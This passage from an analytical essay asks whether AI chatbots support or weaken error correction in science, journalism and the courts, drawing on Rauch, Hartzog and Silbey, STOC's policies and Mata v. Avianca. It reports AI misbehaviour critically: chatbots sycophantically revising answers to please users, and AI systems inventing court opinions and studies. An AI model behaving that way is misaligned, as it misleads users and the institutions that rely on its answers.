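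Owners may also steer answers on purpose, though Hanania doubts they can do so without ruining the product. When Musk tried to make Grok "anti-woke", it began to imitate Nazi accounts, and he abandoned the attempt. Hanania infers that a model can't both reason well and accept its owner's politics, but the episode shows only that a crude attempt failed in public. If Burn-Murdoch is correct that Grok still leans further right than its rivals, a model can differ in politics and remain useful, and few users would notice a lean of that size. Roper adds that users depend on companies with no interest in confronting powerful people with the truth, and that Google has been testing a feature that rewrites other publishers' headlines.

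### Who corrects a chatbot

Even if all three premises held, chatbots would be spreading the network's conclusions, which is different from helping to reach or correct them. Rauch has not discussed the question, so the answer has to come from his rules. Those rules concern how a claim is exposed to criticism, and agreeing with experts doesn't expose it to any. In the 1950s, a chatbot that repeated medical opinion would have told a gay man that he was ill. People eventually corrected that error by disputing the consensus.

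If a newspaper wrongly reports that a government has banned a common painkiller, thousands of people read the same sentence. Any of them may notice the mistake, including pharmacists, the manufacturer and reporters at other papers. The article has a byline, and an editor is responsible for it. The paper prints a correction where its readers can find it, although many who saw the mistake will never see the correction.

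Now suppose a chatbot gives the same false answer to one woman with a headache. Nobody else sees it, so only she can notice the mistake, and she asked because she didn't know the answer. The next person to ask may get different wording or a correct answer. If the woman objects, the chatbot may apologise and amend its answer, but only in her conversation. A man who got the same answer an hour earlier isn't told. The company may never learn of the mistake, and no editor has to sign the correction.

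Full error correction requires somebody to find a false claim, trace it to its source and withdraw it publicly. A chatbot's private answers make each step harder. *Digital Platforms and Epistemic Authority* points out that a search engine shows a ranked list, whereas generative AI combines its material into a single output, so the choices behind the answer are less visible. In Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), Luis Jiménez of the European Broadcasting Union similarly complains that AI companies have inserted themselves between newsrooms and audiences, and that this hides bylines and editorial principles.

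Sycophancy creates a further problem under the fallibilist rule, which keeps every claim open to revision. A sycophantic chatbot readily revises its claims, but it does so because the user is displeased rather than because of new evidence. The empirical rule, which gives no one personal authority, applies mostly to the user. Someone who settles an argument by asking Grok, and accepts the answer because Grok gave it, is treating Grok as an oracle.

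The same tool can also help people apply that rule if they use it differently. In *Power to the laypeople!*, the economist Lionel Page (2026) predicts that AI will reduce experts' power, which appears to be the opposite of Williams's forecast. He discusses Didier Raoult, the French scientist who promoted hydroxychloroquine as a remedy for COVID-19 and answered critics by citing his standing as a doctor and scientist. A viewer who can ask a chatbot what the trials found has less reason to take Raoult's word. The two forecasts are compatible if chatbots give more influence to a field's consensus and less to any individual who claims to speak for it. Rauch's rules would favour both changes.

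The complaint about private answers has a good reply. Chatbots can cite sources, state how sure they are, and answer the same test questions for any number of auditors, which a newspaper columnist would not agree to do. A company that finds a fault can also change the answer for every future user, whereas old newspaper errors circulate for years. Grok's replies on X are public, so other people can dispute them.

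Each of these helps less than it might. Citations work only if they are right and people follow them. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, quotes the Reuters Institute's finding that 42 per cent of chatbot users always or often click through to the original news source. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) gives a lower figure for ChatGPT, where one in four users say they click on links. Statements of doubt help only if they match how uncertain the answer is, and a chatbot that guesses instead of admitting ignorance gives no warning. Audits find patterns of error, but they don't reach the woman with the headache. Grok's public replies often have small audiences, according to *Fact-check?*, and the posts people ask it about overlap little with those that receive Community Notes, the corrections that X's users write together.

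*Who Checks the Fact Checkers*, a philosophy paper, argues that a web of human intermediaries who contest one another's claims may regulate information better than AI guided by expert consensus, and that using such AI to fight misinformation could foreseeably damage this web. For example, a newspaper that loses its readers to chatbots might no longer be able to pay the reporters who would have caught the chatbots' mistakes.

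By Rauch's standard of conduct, a chatbot is currently more like a reference book than a member of the reality-based community. It can bring the community's findings to people who would never read a journal, but it is not accountable for its mistakes. The company behind it could be accountable for them if it published known errors, told affected users about them and let outsiders test its models, which is much of what Rauch expects of a newsroom.

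### Grants and an epistemic constitution

One attempted remedy is to fund better tools. In 2025 the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), an American free-speech group, and the Cosmos Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI and human freedom, announced $1 million in grants for projects that use AI to help people seek the truth. This fits Rauch's belief in open criticism, since a tool that finds the best objection to a user's view does some of the work of a rival scientist. But grants can't make a large AI company correct its answers, and the people who most need to hear objections may be the least likely to install such a tool.

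In January 2026 Michele Loi's *Epistemic Constitutionalism* called for an "epistemic constitution" for the models themselves, a set of explicit rules, open to challenge, for how they form and express beliefs. Loi's motivating case is a bias in leading models, which rate an argument lower when it seems out of line with the politics of its source, such as a case for lower taxes attributed to a socialist. The empirical rule would count that as a mistake, because the argument is the same whoever makes it. Loi would still let models consider a source when there is good reason to. Rauch makes a similar allowance when he lists credentials among the network's norms.

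Loi's constitution would govern how a model reasons, while Rauch's governs how people who disagree deal with each other, and it allows each of them to reason badly. Einstein could reject quantum physics for the rest of his life because other physicists were free to ignore him. A well-written epistemic constitution might make a model fairer and its mistakes easier to dispute, but it could not supply independent critics like those physicists. When millions of people consult one model, their answers come from the same training and share the same blind spots, so a second opinion from that model adds little independent checking.

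## What AI does inside science, journalism and the courts

Scientists, reporters, lawyers and judges now use AI in their own work, so it can affect the institutions in Rauch's network from the inside. Boston University law professors Hartzog and Silbey (2025) make the harshest case against it in *How AI Destroys Institutions*. They posted the paper in December 2025, and the UC Law Journal published it in 2026. In the abstract, which they revised that June, they still call current AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions".

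Their draft cites Rauch's book in five footnotes, all in the part on universities, to support points about objectivity, academic freedom and peer review. The main argument is their own and draws mostly on the sociology of institutions.

### How AI could hollow out an institution

Hartzog and Silbey begin with expertise, which institutions preserve partly because each employee learns the job from the last one and adapts it. They think an institution loses whether AI does the work badly or well. Somebody has to find and repair the mistakes if it does the work badly, and if it does the work well, people lose practice and nobody trains a successor. Rauch's consultant friend created this second problem when he dismissed his junior analysts.

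They also argue that AI cuts decision-making short. An insurer may use a filter to choose which medical bills to pay, and the patient learns only that her costs have risen. She can't dispute a rule she can't see, and the staff who might have questioned it no longer apply it themselves. An AI system also doesn't object at the risk of a career, as a person might. Their example of such a person is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who disobeyed orders by not reporting an apparent American missile launch, which turned out to be a system error.

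Finally, they argue that AI isolates people. In a survey they cite, about half of the workers who received sloppy AI-made work from a colleague came to see that colleague as less creative, capable and reliable, and 42 per cent as less trustworthy. Isolation would hurt Rauch's network, which relies on people criticising each other's work. A researcher who takes a draft to an agreeable chatbot instead of a sceptical colleague may never hear about a fatal flaw in it.

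These mechanisms are plausible, but the evidence for them does not establish Hartzog and Silbey's claim that AI would damage institutions "even in its most optimal deployments". Some of the evidence consists of early failures, such as staff reports that an assistant at the US Food and Drug Administration invented studies. Some comes from a survey in which office workers said they put less effort into critical thinking when they used AI, but the survey did not measure whether they had lost skill.

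### Whether the institutions were sound before AI

Hartzog and Silbey concede that institutions have been "fragile and ineffective for some time", but they say little about why. The economist Arnold Kling had focused on that weakness in his Econlib review of Rauch's book, where he argued that Rauch worries about attacks from outside when he should worry about "the rot from within". Kling thinks universities inflate grades and shelter disciplines that lack rigour. He also cites the media critic Andrey Mir, who argues that opposition to Trump became a business model for the *New York Times*. In *The best Rauch summary*, Kling accepts Rauch's rules and rejects only the assumption that Harvard and the *Times* are basically sound. He wants new institutions to apply the rules.

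Kling does not discuss AI in either piece, but others have since raised a similar objection to Hartzog and Silbey. Paul Horwitz's review on the legal site Jotwell describes a response by Andrew Perlman, the dean of Suffolk University Law School, who asks what AI is supposed to be worse than. Someone who can't afford a lawyer is choosing between imperfect help from AI and no help. Horwitz himself thinks the decay began earlier, and he calls AI an accelerant poured over a house that is already on fire. His example is from 2020, when reporters at the *Times* rebelled over a decision by its opinion editor, although the opinion pages were not their business, and the publisher gave way.

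Rauch does not seem to have answered Kling's review. The two had debated online behaviour in Cato Unbound's *Improving Our Political Culture* (2019), where Rauch argued that incentives and system design matter more than individual manners. In a later reply on Cato Unbound (2019), he predicted that "human-machine partnerships" and redesigned platforms would do more against toxic content than central control. This was one of his few hopeful remarks about machines, though it concerned social media.

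Rauch did answer the same objection in a 2021 interview, when Klutsey raised the writer Martin Gurri's version of it. He says that people should trust the system, not each answer it gives, and that "the test of this system is, does it correct its errors?" His example is the theory that COVID-19 leaked from a laboratory. Many journalists dismissed it too quickly, but a few science reporters kept investigating, and the press later examined its own mistake in public. He concedes that universities and newsrooms need more diversity of viewpoint. In *From Spontaneous Order to Ordered Spontaneity*, Rauch (2023) goes further and grants that institutions enforced racism and homophobia for decades. He thinks Americans were right to want reform but became hostile to institutions themselves.

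This reply doesn't refute Kling, because an institution can correct some errors while protecting others that its members share. But Rauch's test is more useful than a general judgment about whether institutions are healthy. Applying it to each use of AI means asking whether people now find and correct errors more easily, including in institutions that did this badly before.

### Proofs that a computer can check

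Mathematics offers the best case for AI. As the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026) reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP on 23 November 2026. The conjecture, which had been open since the late 1970s, is that the permanent, a number calculated from a square table of numbers, can't be computed with a quantity of additions and multiplications that grows only polynomially with the size of the table. Both proofs come with versions for Lean, a program that checks proofs.

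To use Lean, somebody writes the definitions and the theorem in a formal language. The proof must be in the same language, and Lean accepts it only if every step follows from the axioms or earlier steps under fixed rules. Anyone with a suitable computer can rerun the check, and the result doesn't depend on whether a professor, a teenager or an AI wrote the proof.

Rauch has not discussed such proofs, but they seem to satisfy the empirical rule better than most published research does. The rule requires that anyone be able to check a claim. Readers of an ordinary journal article usually have to trust a few anonymous referees, while readers of a Lean proof can repeat the whole check themselves. People still have to confirm that the formal definitions match what mathematicians mean by VP and VNP, which takes training but is far less work than following the proof.

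The rule does not require many people to understand a result. Few people understood general relativity in 1916, but others could still test it. Mathematicians, however, also read proofs to learn methods they can use elsewhere. If Lean verifies a proof that nobody understands, the theorem is secure, but students can't learn from the proof and researchers can't extend it without going back to the AI. Hartzog and Silbey's worry about expertise therefore remains.

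Their claim that AI systems can recombine existing ideas but "rarely generate truly original" ones also looks weaker now. Two proofs of a conjecture that mathematicians had been unable to prove for more than four decades are evidence against it, although a proof can be new and still combine known methods.

### More papers than reviewers

The theoretical computer scientists who study such problems also have to decide which papers deserve attention, and Lean can't decide that for them. The programme committee of STOC, one of their leading conferences, reports in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that the two previous editions drew about 800 submissions each. In November 2026 the conference's public list, *STOC 2027 Submissions*, showed 1,665. At three reviews per paper, that would mean about 5,000 reviews instead of 2,400.

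The committee says AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Its experimental rules limit each author to five papers, make submissions public under their authors' names, and require a video for each paper in which an author explains the work. Authors and reviewers may both use AI.

The video tests whether any of the named authors can explain the paper, which Lean doesn't check. It also takes an honest author little effort, while someone who generated a paper without understanding it has to learn the material or risk embarrassment. Because the names are published, careless submissions hurt their authors' reputations. But a polished video might hide shallow understanding, and the rules don't add reviewers. Hiring committees face the same problem. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow (2026) reports in *How Will We Judge?* that a group of theory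 faculty want hiring committees to consider no more than three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onward, alongside any earlier ones, and to test how well the candidate understands them.

Outside mathematics, checking usually means running an experiment. Codreanu and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain for Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. The scientists estimated that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, and nearly half used it every day. About 41 per cent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25 per cent said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as AI speeds up some stages of research, the bottleneck moves to later ones such as testing and checking.

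These are scientists' own estimates, from a study that a company selling AI helped run, but the shift makes sense. A chemist who used to think of one promising compound a month may now have ten, while her laboratory can still test only one. Rauch's funnel has grown only at the wide end. Hartzog and Silbey quote Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, making the related point that much of science will need new instruments and experiments because thinking harder about existing data won't be enough.

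A backlog of hypotheses does no harm while they remain labelled as untested. The danger is that scientists publish them on weak evidence because their employers judge them by how many papers they produce. The objections from Kling and from Hartzog and Silbey reinforce each other here, since a field that already rewarded quantity over care will use a faster tool to produce more papers.

### Newsrooms

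Reporters have nothing like Lean to check a news story. *What It Now Takes to Establish a Fact* (Schellmann and Kshirsagar, 2026) describes a workshop that Princeton and New York University held in June 2026 for journalists, researchers and technologists. It reports that AI already helps newsrooms search large collections of documents for patterns, and that many used such tools to find stories in the files on Jeffrey Epstein, the financier and sex offender. A reporter can read any document the software picks out, so a wrong suggestion wastes only a few minutes.

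Software for authenticating pictures works less well. In July 2026 a fake photograph of Senator Mitch McConnell on life support spread online, and detection tools eventually caught it because it carried an invisible watermark from an AI generator. A few days later his office released a real photograph to end the rumours. Some tools found no trace of AI in it and others gave a low probability that it was AI-generated, but none could prove that it was genuine, because finding no trace of AI proves very little. Even where detection works, then, people can still gain from dismissing real evidence as fake, which is known as the liar's dividend.

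Probabilities are also awkward to use. A tool may report 70 per cent confidence that a picture is not AI-generated, but an editor has to publish it or leave it out. If an editor published many pictures with that score and the score was accurate, about three in ten would be AI-generated. Reporters often can't explain where the figure came from, so they can't defend it to readers. Schellmann and Kshirsagar want engineers to build these tools with reporters and let the reporters judge whether the tools work.

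The usual alternative is to check a picture against something else, such as a website, a public record or a call to a witness. AI can now fake those too, so before confirming a fact by phone, a reporter may have to verify who is speaking. Signing files at the camera could help, but an engineer at one North American newsroom found that the newsroom's own software deleted the signatures twice before publication. Some photographers in dangerous places choose cameras without the feature because the data could reveal where they are, so pictures that may be among the most important come with the least proof.

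AI companies also compete with the newsrooms whose reporting they use. For *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* (*Columbia Journalism Review*, March 2025), Klaudia Jaźwińska and Aisvarya Chandrasekar gave eight AI search tools passages from news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and link. The tools got more than 60 per cent of 1,600 queries wrong. Companies have since replaced those models, but the test shows a problem specific to misattribution. If a tool credits a story to the wrong paper, a reader who doubts the story complains to an editor who never published it, and the paper that paid for the reporting doesn't get the complaint or the reader.

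### Courts

In law, opponents have a direct interest in finding each other's mistakes. On The Jim Rutt Show, Rauch traced the idea of a fact to the law, because courts needed facts to decide cases. He said lawyers are not allowed to bring made-up ones.

In *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury case in New York, the plaintiff's lawyers filed a brief in 2023 that cited decisions invented by ChatGPT. The airline's lawyers looked for the cases and couldn't find them. The judge ordered the plaintiff's lawyers to produce copies, and they handed over opinions that ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He also ordered them to write to their client and to each real judge whom the fake opinions named as an author.

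In this case, error correction was complete. The airline's lawyers found the false claims, the judge traced them to their source, and a public ruling exposed them. It worked because a legal citation is easy to check and a lawyer had signed the brief. Anyone who signs a filing in an American federal court vouches that they have made a reasonable inquiry. Blaming a machine for the mistake doesn't help, since the signature covers the machine's work too.

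The sanction has not stopped the practice. By late 2025 a public database kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin listed several hundred decisions in which courts had dealt with material invented by AI. Courts therefore catch many inventions, but the database doesn't include the ones they miss. Many of the people who submitted this material had no lawyer. Perlman's comparison applies to them, because AI may give them their only chance of making an argument, but they are also the least able to check its output.

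Faked evidence is harder to catch than a faked citation, since no library lists every genuine recording. Suppose a tenant offers a voice message in which her landlord threatens her. Under the existing federal rules, she must give the court sufficient evidence for a jury to find that the message is real, and her own testimony may be enough. The landlord's lawyer can then ask her when the message arrived, whether it is still on the phone, and why the phone company has no record of the call. This cross-examination helps test whether the recording is real, and she risks prosecution if she lies.

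Cross-examination works less well if the tenant is honest and somebody else sent her the fake message, because she will sincerely say she recognises the voice. It also lets the landlord call a real message a deepfake and make her pay for an expert to prove otherwise. In a dispute over a month's rent, the expert might cost more than the rent.

A separate proposal, Federal Rule of Evidence 707, concerns evidence that a party openly presents as the work of a machine, such as software's estimate of a car's speed from a video. If an engineer gave that estimate in court, the judge would first ask whether it rested on enough data and on a reliable method, reliably applied. Without the engineer, the judge might not ask those questions. The proposed rule would hold machine-generated evidence to the standard for expert witnesses. The federal judiciary's rule-makers published it for comment in August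 2025. Comments closed in February 2026, and the rule is not in force. It would not deal with deepfakes, which their makers present as ordinary recordings.

Hartzog and Silbey are most convincing when the AI helps to make the decision. They imagine a judge who gives a defendant an unusually long sentence because an AI system has calculated the best length in a way nobody can explain. The defendant's lawyer has no witness to cross-examine and no reasoning to challenge on appeal. Nobody could show that the sentence was fair, or find the mistake if it wasn't.

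### Who pays for the checking

AI errors are easiest to correct when they are easy to check. A false proof fails in the proof checker Lean no matter who wrote it, so mathematicians hardly need to punish anyone for it. An invented citation in a court filing takes a few minutes to find, and the lawyer who signed the filing must answer for it. Experiments and recordings are much harder to check, so it matters more that somebody answers for the claims based on them.

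STOC's video, the lawyer's signature and Rule 707 are all meant to move some of the work of checking back to the person making the claim, because AI has made claims easy to produce while many remain hard to test. This works only where an institution can keep a claim out, as conferences can by refusing a paper and courts can by excluding a recording. An editor can also refuse a picture, but the person who faked it can post it elsewhere anonymously, and reporters must then spend their own time and money to show that it is false. Journalism is therefore the most exposed of the three, and would be even if every newsroom used AI well.
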